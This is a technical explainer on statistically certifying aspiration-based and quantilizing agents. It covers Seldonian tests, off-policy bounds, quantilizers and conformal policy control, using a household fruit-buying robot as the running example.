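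More data can eventually make a new policy possible, but running the old policy for longer is a slow way to learn about actions it avoids. If it takes an action once in a hundred trips, collecting 20 records of that action takes about 2,000 trips, and if it never takes the action, there will be no records. The household could instead have the robot try the action on a random 5% of days. Collecting 20 records would then take about 400 days and change the average by at most 0.3 apples, provided the action can't do any other harm. But 20 bus trips would still leave the probability of arrival uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction.

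The last option is to widen the target. If the household accepted any average between 2 and 4.25 apples, 1,000 trips would normally be enough to certify the old policy. The household would have less control, since its average could then be up to 1.75 apples more than it wanted. It also has to choose the range before looking at the data, because a range drawn around the observed average would let almost any policy pass.

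## Can a confidence bound certify a target instead of a minimum?

A household that accepts any average between 2 and 3 apples has turned its target of 2.5 into an aspiration [l, u], with l = 2 and u = 3. Most of the certificates described so far bound the expected return from one side only. To certify an interval, the safety test has to check both ends. In the Seldonian framework, the household would write two measures of undesirable behaviour for a policy θ with expected return μ(θ):

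g₁(θ) = l − μ(θ) and g₂(θ) = μ(θ) − u.

The constraint function g₁ is positive when the policy yields too little on average, and g₂ is positive when it yields too much. Thomas and colleagues give each constraint its own error probability, but they note that a user can combine several constraints into one if all of them must hold together. Here the combined constraint is |μ(θ) − 2.5| − 0.5 ≤ 0, which has the same form as the limit in their experiment with students' grades.

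The obvious test computes a lower and an upper bound on μ(θ), each with an error probability of δ/2, and approves the policy if both bounds lie between 2 and 3. Both bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so a policy whose μ(θ) lies outside the target range passes with probability at most δ.

### Both tests can use the full δ

Splitting δ between the two tests is valid but stricter than necessary. Suppose a policy's true average is 3.4 apples. It meets the lower limit, so the procedure can wrongly approve it only if the test for the upper limit wrongly passes it. If that happens with probability at most δ, the procedure approves the policy with probability at most δ. The same reasoning applies to a policy that averages less than 2. No policy can average both less than 2 and more than 3, so each test can use the full δ.

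Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) traces it to Berger (1982). *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule to certify machine learning models against several limits. The rule requires the household to fix the candidate before the test, and it covers only the decision to approve. If the household also wants an interval that contains μ(θ) with 95% probability whether or not the policy passes, it still has to split δ.

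The table shows how many trips Hoeffding's inequality requires for a given margin on each side when the candidate itself makes the trips. Returns range from 0 to 6 apples, and δ = 0.05. These and all later trip counts are calculations for the household example, not experimental results.

| Margin in apples | Trips with δ/2 per side | Trips with δ per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,063 | 863 |
| 0.125 | 4,250 | 3,452 |
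| 0.05 | 26,560 | 21,570 |
| 0.01 | About 664,000 | About 539,000 |

With a margin of 0.25, a candidate passes if its observed average lies between 2.25 and 2.75. The bus route that aims at 2.5 apples would almost always pass. With fewer than 216 trips, the margin exceeds 0.5, and no candidate can pass because no average between 2 and 3 is that far from both ends of the range. More powerful tests exist for normally distributed data, but according to *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, they can lead to counterintuitive conclusions.

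With the approximate t test, about 185 trips on the bus route give a margin of 0.25.

### Why no amount of data certifies an exact value

Halving the margin takes four times as many trips, so the number of trips grows without limit as the interval narrows to a point. No procedure, whether or not it uses Hoeffding's inequality, can usefully certify an exact value from a finite number of trips.

Suppose a procedure uses data from 1,000 trips to decide whether to certify that the bus route averages exactly 2.5 apples. The route averages 3.75 · p apples, where p is the probability that the bus arrives, so the average is 2.5 only if p is exactly 2/3. If p is larger by one millionth, the certificate is false, and the procedure must issue it with probability at most δ.

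But 1,000 trips are hardly ever enough to tell these two buses apart. We can imagine them running side by side, with a one-in-a-million chance each day that only one of them arrives. The chance that their records differ after 1,000 days is then at most one in a thousand, so the procedure certifies the bus that is exactly on target with probability at most δ + 0.001. The same argument works for even smaller differences between the buses, so this probability cannot exceed δ. With δ = 0.05, the procedure would approve a perfect policy at most 5% of the time, and it could do as well by ignoring the trips and approving at random 5% of the time.

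The same argument applies at the ends of an interval, where a policy that averages exactly 2 or exactly 3 apples rarely passes. A better estimator can reduce the number of trips needed for a given margin, but halving that margin will still take about four times as many. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves, for problems with a single decision, that the worst-case squared error of any estimator shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/n.

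An aspiration-based agent can aim at a single point because it takes the bus's probability of 2/3 as known. Dima and colleagues' algorithm remains correct even if its aspiration sets shrink to single points. A certificate, however, needs a set with some width in every direction the user wants to test.

### Aspirations with several quantities

When an aspiration covers several quantities, Dima and colleagues describe it as a convex polytope, a region with flat faces. Each face is a limit of the form

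c₁μ₁ + c₂μ₂ + … + c_dμ_d ≤ b,

where μ₁ to μ_d are the expected returns for the d quantities and the other letters are fixed numbers. To test a face, the household computes the same weighted sum from the returns of every episode. The expected value of this sum is the left-hand side, so each face needs only an ordinary one-sided bound.

In the earlier fruit example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. Dima and colleagues write this as an aspiration in which the expected numbers of apples and oranges add up to exactly 10, which no data can certify. If the shopper instead accepts an expected total between 9.5 and 10.5, three faces need testing: the two limits on the total, and the requirement that the expected cost in euros be no higher than the expected number of pieces. The faces that require the numbers of apples and oranges to be at least zero need no test,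 because those numbers can't be negative.

Each of the k faces can be tested at the full δ, rather than the δ/k a union bound would use, because a policy outside the polytope violates at least one face and can pass only if the test of that face wrongly approves it. This holds even though all the tests use the same episodes. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states the rule in terms of p-values, where a p-value is the smallest error probability at which a test would still approve. The p-value for the whole polytope is the largest of those for its faces. The method may be conservative, because a policy that violates several faces has to pass several tests that should reject it.

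Extra faces still require more data, because a good policy has to pass every test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) analyzes this for companies that require several measurements to meet their limits before they launch a product. Each test can keep the full allowed probability of a wrong approval, but the company has to allow for the greater risk that a good product fails at least one test.

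In the bus route example, with 185 trips and the t test, each end of the interval wrongly rejects the route about 5% of the time, so together they reject it about 10% of the time. With ten equally tight faces, the chance of wrongly rejecting it could reach 50%. To keep that chance at 10%, we could let each test wrongly reject the route only 1% of the time, which would take about 46% more trips.

For faces that limit the probability of an event, the choice of bound matters a great deal. Suppose the household wants the robot to damage something on at most one trip in a thousand. The basic form of Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million trips without any damage. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a bound that combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with one by Bentkus, and it requires only 2,995.

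### An upper bound from the old policy's records

Testing the candidate on its own trips may be too risky. If the household uses records from the old policy instead, it has to use importance weights. Capping the weighted returns gives a valid lower bound but not a valid upper bound.

The solution is to put a lower bound on what the candidate fails to collect. Scale the returns so that every return R lies between 0 and 1. Then 1 − R also lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value under the candidate is 1 − μ. Multiply each episode's value of 1 − R by its importance weight w, and apply the capped bound to the results. This gives a number L for which 1 − μ ≥ L with probability at least 1 − δ, and therefore

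μ ≤ 1 − L.

Thomas's 2015 dissertation makes this argument and advises flipping the returns before weighting them. If the household instead flipped the weighted returns, their long upper tail would become a long lower tail, and capping would not help. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* calls the method the "mirroring trick", credits Thomas and colleagues with its first use in off-policy evaluation, and applies it to betting bounds. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) expresses it slightly differently, subtracting a constant from each return before weighting and adding it back at the end. Subtracting the smallest possible return suits a lower bound and subtracting the largest suits an upper bound, so a two-sided interval requires two separate estimates.

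In the apple example, the household counts how far each trip falls short of six apples. The old policy and the candidate are the same as in the earlier reweighting example.

| Recorded day | Probability | Weight | Weighted apples | Weighted missing apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus doesn't arrive | 1/6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Bus, one pack | 1/6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Bus, two packs | 1/6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

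The weighted missing apples average 21/6, or 3.5, and 6 − 3.5 is the candidate's expected return of 2.5.

### What happens when the records have gaps

The mirrored bound remains valid when the old policy never took some of the actions that the candidate would take. Thomas and colleagues prove that the ordinary lower bound holds in this case, and their proof requires only that returns are never negative. Since 1 − R is also never negative, L is still a valid lower bound on 1 − μ, and 1 − L is a valid upper bound on μ.

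If the old policy had always bought a single pack, the records would lack the bus trips with six apples. The average of the weighted apples would fall to 1.5, but the weighted missing apples would still average 3.5, because a trip with six apples has none missing. With unlimited data, the household would therefore learn that the candidate averages between 1.5 and 2.5 apples.

That interval is correct, but more of these records would not narrow it. In general, the remaining width equals the full range of returns times the probability that the candidate produces an episode the old policy could not. Here that is 6 · 1/6, or one apple. The candidate averages exactly 2.5, but no number of these records could certify it for the aspiration from 2 to 3.

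The upper bound also requires the household to know the largest possible return, whereas for the lower bound it only has to know that no return is negative. If the shop sometimes adds free apples, so that the robot can bring home more than six, the upper bound may fail.

### Why the upper bound is often looser

In the table, a day when the bus doesn't arrive adds nothing to the weighted apples, whatever its weight, but its weighted missing apples are 12, the largest value in the table. A low return therefore offsets a large weight in the lower bound but not in the upper bound.

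As a result, the variance is 25.25 for the missing apples and 13.25 for the apples. If the household uses the t test and wants each end of the interval to wrongly refuse the candidate no more than 5% of the time, it needs about 570 recorded trips for the lower end and about 1,090 for the upper end, compared with about 185 trips by the candidate itself. If the household is sure that the records have no gaps, it can use the weighted apples for both ends to avoid the extra noise. This works for the t test, but an exact upper bound would need a limit on the weights, and an overlooked gap would invalidate either version.

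The difference can be much larger when most returns are near zero. In the advertising simulator, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode, so at least 92% of its episodes had no clicks. Each of these episodes adds zero to the estimate for the lower bound but its full weight to the estimate for the upper bound.

Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, study this asymmetry for problems with a single decision. An average of non-negative weighted rewards can be far too high but not far too low, so they bound the two errors with different inequalities. They found that earlier methods, which bounded both errors in the same way, were needlessly conservative. In their analysis, the penalty for poor overlap is multiplied by the reward, so it nearly vanishes for a policy that receives almost no reward. If the reward is replaced by 1 minus the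 reward, the same policy incurs almost the full penalty.

The upper bound can also be tighter than the lower bound. This depends on the returns of the heavily weighted episodes, those that resemble the candidate's behaviour. In Thomas's grid world, the candidate's expected return was about 0.9, so these episodes would typically have small values of 1 − R.

### What should replace the maximized objective?

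Among the policies it expects to pass, a Seldonian algorithm still looks for the one with the highest value of an objective f. If the only constraint is a floor of two apples and f is the expected return, the household gets a maximizer that brings home six apples whenever it can. Adding a ceiling of three prevents this, but with a margin of 0.25, the search will still favour policies that it predicts will average about 2.75, and more data will let it move closer to 3. If f measures something else, such as money saved, the limits on apples may hardly restrict the search.

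Other certification methods also keep an objective. For example, *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) looks for settings that hold several risks within their limits and then optimizes another quantity. But the safety test never uses f, so the household can replace f without affecting the proof.

The simplest replacement for the objective is a constant, which makes all policies equally good. The search then returns the first policy it reaches that is predicted to pass. This removes the deliberate pressure, but the choice then depends on where the search starts and how it moves, which the household may understand no better than it understood the objective.

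Choosing at random makes the selection explicit. Dima and colleagues suggest this for individual actions, by analogy with quantilizers, agents that choose randomly among the options that score above some threshold. A random action is unlikely to be unusually harmful. Suppose 1% of the suitable policies do damage that nobody measures. A random draw selects one of these policies 1% of the time, while a maximizer could select one every time if the damage also saves money. But if most of the suitable policies are harmful, a random choice will usually be harmful too.

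The household can make the draw before or after the test. If it first draws one policy from those that the search predicts will pass, only that policy needs a test, at the full δ. If it tests first, it must limit the probability that any policy passes wrongly. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it may then choose among the policies that passed in any way, even using the test data. A union bound over twenty candidates would double the number of episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires. To avoid this increase, the household can fix an order in advance, test the candidates one after another at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. Because the aspiration is convex, the household can also draw a different certified policy each day and its overall average will remain within the limits.

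A third option is to let f be the distance from the policy's average to the nearest end of the interval. This favours policies that average close to 2.5 apples, which are the most likely to pass and need the least data. It also removes any reward for bringing home more than that. But f still depends only on the average, so the three ways of aiming at 2.5 apples in the earlier table all get the same score, including the coin toss between a maximizer and a minimizer.

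The criteria that Dima and colleagues propose for choosing actions do address this. They include a low variance of the return, similarity to a default policy, and a low "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make its environment if it malfunctioned or tried to. They advise against minimizing any such criterion outright, since that would be another form of optimization. Instead, the agent should choose each option with a probability proportional to

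exp(−β · loss),

where the loss combines the criteria and β determines how strongly they count. With β = 0, the choice is purely random, and with a very large β, the agent nearly always takes the option with the lowest loss.

The household could apply this formula to whole policies. The three ways of aiming at 2.5 apples have a return variance of 8.75 for the coin toss, 4.25 for the bus and 1.25 for the choice between staying in and walking. If the loss is the variance and β = 0.5, the household picks the coin toss with probability 2%, the bus with probability 18%, and the choice between staying in and walking with probability 80%.

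Some of these criteria again require a model. To compute the disordering potential, the household would have to know or learn the transition probabilities. Errors in these probabilities would make the choice of policy worse but would not invalidate the certificate for the number of apples, because the test uses only the recorded returns and the action probabilities.

The household can also turn a criterion into a constraint if it can measure that criterion in every episode. One example is the expected square of the number of apples, which is large when the returns vary widely. It is 15 for the coin toss, 10.5 for the bus and 7.5 for staying in or walking. The household could add a third face that limits this value to 13. The coin toss would then pass at most 5% of the time, while the other two would almost always pass after 863 trips of their own. Chandak and colleagues show how to bound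 the variance itself from an old policy's records, which takes more care because the variance of the weighted returns is not the variance of the candidate's returns.

Such a face comes with a guarantee, which a preference in f does not. But each one adds a condition that a good policy might fail, and the algorithm still has to choose among the policies that satisfy them all.

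## What does closeness to a trusted policy buy?

Limits on measured quantities do not cover harms that nobody measures. The household can limit the risk of such harms by keeping the new policy close to one it already trusts. If no episode is more than k times as likely under the new policy as under the trusted one, so that no importance weight exceeds k, then no kind of accident is more than k times as likely either. For example, if k is 3 and the robot broke something on one trip in a thousand under the trusted policy, it will do so on at most three trips in a thousand under the new one.

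The same number, k, also limits how much data a certificate needs. Importance weights average 1, so if none exceeds k, their average square is at most k. n recorded episodes are then worth at least about n/k episodes from the new policy, by the rule of thumb for effective sample size.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer around this limit in a 2016 paper. It ranks actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution γ. This distribution could describe how likely a person is to take each action. With q = 1 the agent then imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

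The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer takes each of them with probability γ(a)/q and never takes the others. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most

Σ [γ(a)/q] · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. With q = 0.1 the expected cost can grow tenfold, and with q = 0.01 a hundredfold. Nobody has to know what the cost is. Mistakes in the ranking make the agent less useful but don't affect the bound.

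According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. If some action had a ratio above 1/q, a cost that arose only from that action would exceed the limit. Every ratio must therefore stay at or below 1/q, and expected utility is highest when the best actions get the full 1/q. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method as almost as good: draw N actions and take the best. This returns any given action with probability at most N · γ(a), so it multiplies the expected cost by at most N.

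How much safety the bound provides depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human text as the base, and warns that it might imitate a person with bad intentions. It also argues that lowering q makes the agent more dangerous to the extent that it makes the agent more powerful. A commenter there adds that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

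The household's old policy illustrates the first of these cases. It chose with equal probability between walking and taking the bus, and between planning to buy one pack and planning to buy two, so it followed each of four plans a quarter of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 always picks the best plan, which is to walk and buy two packs, so it behaves exactly like a maximizer.

But the proof of the cost bound doesn't use the ranking, so the household can draw from any set of plans with a total base probability of q. If it drops the two plans with two packs, the robot walks or takes the bus as before but always buys one pack. It averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 apples, exactly the target, and no plan is more than twice as likely as before. One reply to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* argues that avoiding the highest scores can be optimal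 even without a target, if the measured utility becomes a bad guide to the true one quickly enough away from familiar behaviour.

### Quantilizing once or at every step

The cost bound applies to a single draw. An agent that draws a whole plan at the start of an episode keeps the factor 1/q throughout. If it instead quantilizes at each of T steps, the per-step ratios multiply, as importance weights do, and the factor can reach (1/q)ᵀ.

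Suppose a harm requires twenty particular choices in a row, and the trusted policy makes each of them half of the time. The harm then occurs in about one episode in a million. Quantilizing over whole plans with q = 1/2 at most doubles that rate. But an agent that quantilizes at every step with q = 1/2 might make the harmful choice every time, causing the harm in every episode. To limit the increase to a factor of 10 over the 20 steps, q would have to be about 0.89 at each step, which leaves little room to improve on the trusted policy.

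The growth comes from harms that depend on a combination of choices. If the household's days don't affect one another and harms add up, the robot can quantilize separately each morning and its yearly harm will still be at most 1/q times the old level.

### Choosing the limit from data

A quantilizer's user has to choose q, but the method doesn't show how to derive it from a tolerable failure rate. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, describes a way to choose a similar limit from data.

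The method builds on conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others published in 2024. Suppose a program has a setting that makes it more cautious, and greater caution never increases its loss. The user has n examples, no loss exceeds B, and the expected loss on the next example should be at most α. Conformal risk control picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

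The extra B counts the next example as if it had the largest possible loss. With 99 examples, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the recorded losses may total at most 9. If the next example is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its expected loss is at most α.

Choosing a policy is harder. If the household estimates every candidate's risk from the trusted policy's records and picks the boldest one that looks safe, it will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Instead of testing one candidate on fresh data, as a Seldonian algorithm does, Prinster and colleagues arrange the candidates in a single line, from the trusted policy π₀ to an optimized but untested policy π₁, and calibrate how far along it to go:

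1. Set aside records of π₀ that played no part in training π₁.
2. Start with a small number β. Define a capped policy that takes action a in situation x with probability min( π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) ) / ψ, where ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Weight each recorded loss by the capped policy's probability of the recorded action divided by that of π₀. Add an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, B. Compute the weighted average loss.
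4. If it is at most α, increase β and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last β that passed.

Suppose the trusted policy takes the bus on 20% of days and walks on the rest, while the optimized policy takes the bus on 90%. The loss is 1 when the robot comes home with nothing and 0 otherwise, and the household accepts α = 0.2. The household has records of 300 trips, 60 of them by bus, and 20 of the 60 bus trips failed.

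| β | Days by bus | Largest ratio to the trusted policy | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 67% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.31 |

The search stops at a β of about 0.68, and the robot then takes the bus on 58% of days. If the bus really fails one time in three, up to 60% of days would have been acceptable. With only 15 trips in the same proportions, the imaginary record would count for more and the search would stop at 33% of days. Dividing by ψ makes the largest ratio differ from β. At β = 1, for example, the robot takes the bus 3.3 times as often as before.

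The expected loss can slightly exceed α. A larger β doesn't always mean a larger loss, so the proof of conformal risk control no longer applies, and the new theorem gives

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The theorem also requires that the trusted policy's own expected loss be at most α and that all the policies give positive probability to the same actions. It needs no assumption about how smoothly the environment responds, because the cap makes the policy itself change smoothly: multiplying β by some factor never changes an action's probability by more than that factor.

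### Enforcing the cap

To act, the agent draws a proposal from π₁ and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β · π₀(a|x) / π₁(a|x) ).

If it rejects the proposal, it draws again. In the example, the robot always accepts walking and accepts the bus about 15% of the time, so it needs around four draws per trip. This procedure, called rejection sampling, doesn't require computing ψ. When β is small, drawing from π₀ with a corresponding acceptance rule is usually faster.

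This lets the method regulate a model that someone else has trained. The agent must be able to compute the probability that each policy gives the proposed action, and any rejection must come before the agent acts. A language model can discard an entire draft, but a robot can't undo a trip. To cover several steps, the robot would have to either sample and check a complete plan before leaving home, or apply the cap at every step and let the ratios multiply across steps.

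### Three experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on medical question answering, active learning and a simulation of biomolecular design.

The medical experiment used about 5,000 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered them, GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. A generalized form of conformal risk control set a confidence threshold, and the program deleted claims below it. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share if it removes true claims faster than false ones. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share stayed at or below the target at all 20 target levels, which ranged from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn then Test, was more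 cautious because it gives a high-probability guarantee. The method adjusted a confidence threshold, so the experiment is not evidence about capping a policy.

In active learning, a program chooses which data to collect next. The three datasets covered a robot arm (8,192 records), the noise of aircraft wings (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). The program started with 48 records and picked ten more, one at a time, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. The researchers made unusual records more likely to count as infeasible, so this selection rule tended to pick infeasible ones. With α = 0.2, the capped policy kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while its prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

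In a test on biomolecular design, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. An artificial scoring function simulated the search for better molecules and ruled some sequences infeasible. Without a cap, the infeasible share quickly rose above 80% during 20 rounds of further training. The cap held it down, and values of α above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. A limit of 60% makes sense here because an infeasible design wastes only one evaluation, but such a limit would be useless for insulin doses.

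The last two experiments used data from several successive policies. Computing the exact weights would have required summing over every possible order of the data, which is impractical, so the researchers treated the earlier policies as one mixture and estimated the largest weight from a sample. The theorem covers only exact weights, so the results show that the approximation worked in these tasks but don't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

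### Average and high-probability guarantees

Conformal policy control limits the expected loss averaged over everything random, including the calibration data. A Seldonian algorithm limits how often, across possible datasets, it returns a policy that breaks the constraint. A procedure can satisfy either condition and violate the other.

Suppose the failure rate should be at most 10%, and δ = 0.05. On 80% of datasets, one procedure returns a policy that never fails, and on the other 20% it returns a policy that fails half the time. Its average failure rate is exactly 10%, but its probability of returning an unacceptable policy is 0.2, four times δ. On 96% of datasets, another procedure returns a policy with a failure rate of 10%, and on the remaining 4% it returns one that always fails. This procedure satisfies the Seldonian condition, but its average failure rate is 13.6%.

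A high-probability guarantee implies an average guarantee that is only somewhat weaker. If the failure rate is at most 5% with probability 95%, the average can't exceed 0.95 · 5% + 5%, or 9.75%. Deriving a high-probability guarantee from an average one requires a much lower average failure rate. An average of α only implies that the failure rate exceeds 10% on at most a share α/0.1 of datasets, so to bring this share down to 5%, the household would need an average failure rate of 0.5%.

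Prinster and colleagues conclude that neither high-probability nor average guarantees are strictly better. High-probability bounds are more conservative but protect against bad cases, while average bounds are tighter but permit occasional violations. They consider average guarantees natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular situation. A manufacturer that calibrates thousands of robots on separate data might care mainly about their total failures, but a household has only one robot, calibrated on one dataset.

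Averaging over datasets is especially misleading for a target. Suppose the target is 2.5 apples, and a procedure returns a policy that averages zero apples on half of all datasets and one that averages five on the other half. The overall average is on target, but no household gets a robot that averages 2.5 apples. An aspiration tolerates variation from day to day because one household's good and bad days balance out over time, but a household whose robot averages zero apples gains nothing from another household's robot averaging five.

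### Is a modest target cheaper to certify?

A target of 2.5 apples seems to demand less than a maximum of six, so one might expect it to require a smaller departure from past behaviour and therefore less data. But the price depends on how far the target is from what the trusted policy already achieves. Let μ₀ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the trusted policy's returns, μ the candidate's expected return, w an episode's importance weight and G its return. If the records have no gaps, then because the weights average 1,

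μ − μ₀ = average of (w − 1) · (G − μ₀).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

average of w² ≥ 1 + (μ − μ₀)² / σ².

The old policy that chose evenly among four plans averages 3.75 apples with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The smallest possible average squared weight is therefore 1.33 for a candidate that averages 2.5 apples and 2.08 for one that averages six. Real candidates do worse, because the robot can't control the bus:

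| Candidate | Average apples | Average squared weight | Value of 1,000 recorded trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or bus as before, always one pack | 2.5 | 1.83 | About 550 |
| Always the bus, two packs a quarter of the time | 2.5 | 2.33 | About 430 |
| Always walk, always two packs | 6 | 4 | 250 |

Here the modest target is indeed easier to certify, and the policy the household uses to reach it also matters. With the t test and the same error rates as in the earlier bus-route calculation, certifying an average between 2 and 3 apples takes about 380 recorded trips for the one-pack policy instead of about 1,090.

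A different trusted policy can reverse the result. Suppose another household's robot has always walked and has bought two packs on 95% of days and one pack on the rest. For a target of three apples, the new policy must always buy one pack, 20 times as often as before. Only about 50 of a thousand recorded trips are then evidence about the new policy, compared with about 950 for a policy that maximizes. If the old robot never bought exactly one pack, we can't certify the modest target from its records.

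Conformal policy control is stricter still because it must start from a policy that already meets the limit. If the limit is an average of three apples, the first household can't start from its old policy, which averages 3.75. It could start from the earlier mixture of the old policy and staying in, which averages 2.5, as long as it trusts the robot to stay in on a third of all days.

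## Can the step-by-step aspiration method run on learned values with a stated error?

The certificates so far cover a finished policy from the start of an episode. If a policy passes the test for 2 to 3 apples, the household knows the policy's average over whole trips, but not what to expect once the robot is in the market. Decision Algorithm 1, by contrast, guarantees that in every state the robot reaches, its current target is feasible and its expected remaining return equals that target. Dima and colleagues build their general algorithm on the same rule, letting the agent choose at each step any new aspirations that are feasible and whose average lies within the current one.

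This guarantee relies on feasibility intervals computed from a correct model. An agent that learns the intervals from data will get them slightly wrong, and because it uses them at every step, the errors could add up.

### An error bound from the theorem's own proof

The derivation below extends the proof of Algorithm 1 to give an error bound for learned values. This extension is not a published theorem.

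L̂ and Ĥ are the learned lower and upper ends of the feasibility intervals. Without knowing anything about the environment, the designer can enforce that L̂(s) is the smallest L̂(s,a) over all actions, that Ĥ(s) is the largest Ĥ(s,a), that both are zero in terminal states, and that no lower end is above its upper end. Under these conditions, the agent can still find two candidate actions and mix them so that their action-aspirations average exactly to e(s), because it knows its own action probabilities.

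An error can enter only when the environment draws the next state. Define the violation of the Bellman equation for L̂ as

v_L(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + L̂(s′)] − L̂(s,a),

where T is again the true transition probability, and define v_H in the same way for Ĥ. With correct values, both are zero. The agent still places each new aspiration at the relative position λ in the next state's interval. If everything after this step went to plan, the expected return after action a would be

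Σ T(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + e(s′)] = e(s,a) + (1 − λ) · v_L(s,a) + λ · v_H(s,a).

Since λ lies between 0 and 1, the error is a weighted average of the two violations. If no violation is larger than ε in either direction, one step adds an error of at most ε. Let H, without brackets, be the number of steps in the longest episode. Working backwards from the end, as in the original proof, gives

|expected return − aspiration| ≤ Hε.

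We can check this with the robot that has the wrong bus timetable. It assigns the bus an interval of 2 to 4 apples, but the bus arrives on only half of the days, so the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations are 1.5 and 3, and the violations are −0.5 and −1. With a target of 2.5 apples, λ is 1/4 and the error is 0.75 · (−0.5) + 0.25 · (−1) = −0.625, the same shortfall as before. With ε = 1 and two steps, the bound is 2 apples, about three times the actual shortfall.

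The same argument works from any state. With h steps left, the expected remaining return is within hε of the agent's current target, so the tolerance shrinks as the episode goes on. The ends of the learned intervals are also within hε of the true ones, so a target can be infeasible by at most hε. The bound holds for every valid choice of candidate actions, so the designer can still base that choice on safety.

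The result also holds for several quantities. The agent's aspiration is then a weighted average of the values of the d + 1 reference policies, and the error in each quantity is the average of their violations with the same weights. If the aspiration is a set instead of a point, the expected return lies within Hε of the set in each quantity.

### Measuring the violations

The bound is useful only if the household knows ε. It can find out with the same split of the data that a Seldonian algorithm uses:

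1. Learn L̂ and Ĥ on one part of the data, by any method, and then leave them unchanged.
2. In the other part, collect n records of each state-action pair. Each record gives one measurement of r + L̂(s′) and one of r + Ĥ(s′).
3. Compare the averages of these measurements with L̂(s,a) and Ĥ(s,a), and use a concentration inequality to bound the true violations.
4. If no violation can be larger than the permitted miss divided by H, use the learned values. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

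This requires no importance weights, because once the agent has taken action a in state s, the next state doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. Records from any policy can therefore be used. However, the state description has to be complete, while a test of whole episodes works even if the description leaves out something that affects the robot's bus.

The price is high. Suppose episodes have 20 steps, returns lie between 0 and 20, there are 1,000 state-action pairs, and the household permits a miss of 1 with δ = 0.05. Then ε can be at most 1/20, or 0.05. There are two learned functions and two directions in which each can be wrong, so the household needs 4,000 bounds, each with an error probability of δ/4,000. Hoeffding's margin must be no larger than ε:

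20 · √( ln(80,000) / (2n) ) ≤ 0.05.

This gives an n of about 900,000 records per pair, or 900 million in total. The household needs only 738 episodes to bound the average return of one fixed policy to within ±1. Both figures are calculations, not experimental results, and both are minimums because they assume the observed averages exactly match the required values. Reserving half of the tolerance for deviations from those values would quadruple both figures.

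### Which parts of the price are worst-case?

The calculation assumes that every step has the largest permitted violation and that all the errors have the same sign. If the agent overestimates in some states and underestimates in others, the errors partly cancel. The actual miss is the expected sum of the errors at the pairs the agent visits, so a large error at a pair it almost never visits hardly matters. Running a finished policy for 738 episodes measures this sum directly, but it doesn't show whether the robot is on target from a particular state mid-episode.

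Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that a single step can change the expected return by the full 20. The table shows how the number of records falls if we change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Records per pair |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 900,000 |
| Each step adds between 0 and 1 to the return, and steps with more of the episode ahead get a larger share of the permitted miss | 250,000 |
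| The household only wants to know whether to approve the values, so each test can use the full δ | 240,000 |
| The measurements for any one pair differ by at most 2 | 9,000 |

The third row uses the same rule as the test of an aspiration with several faces. This rule also reduces the number of episodes needed to certify a fixed policy, from 738 to 600. The last row will often be the most realistic, because after one step of a long episode the robot's prospects are usually similar whatever happened.

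If episodes have length H, the number of records needed grows as H² when the range stays the same, and as H⁴ when the range grows in proportion to H. This growth is steep, but the weights in off-policy evaluation can grow exponentially with H.

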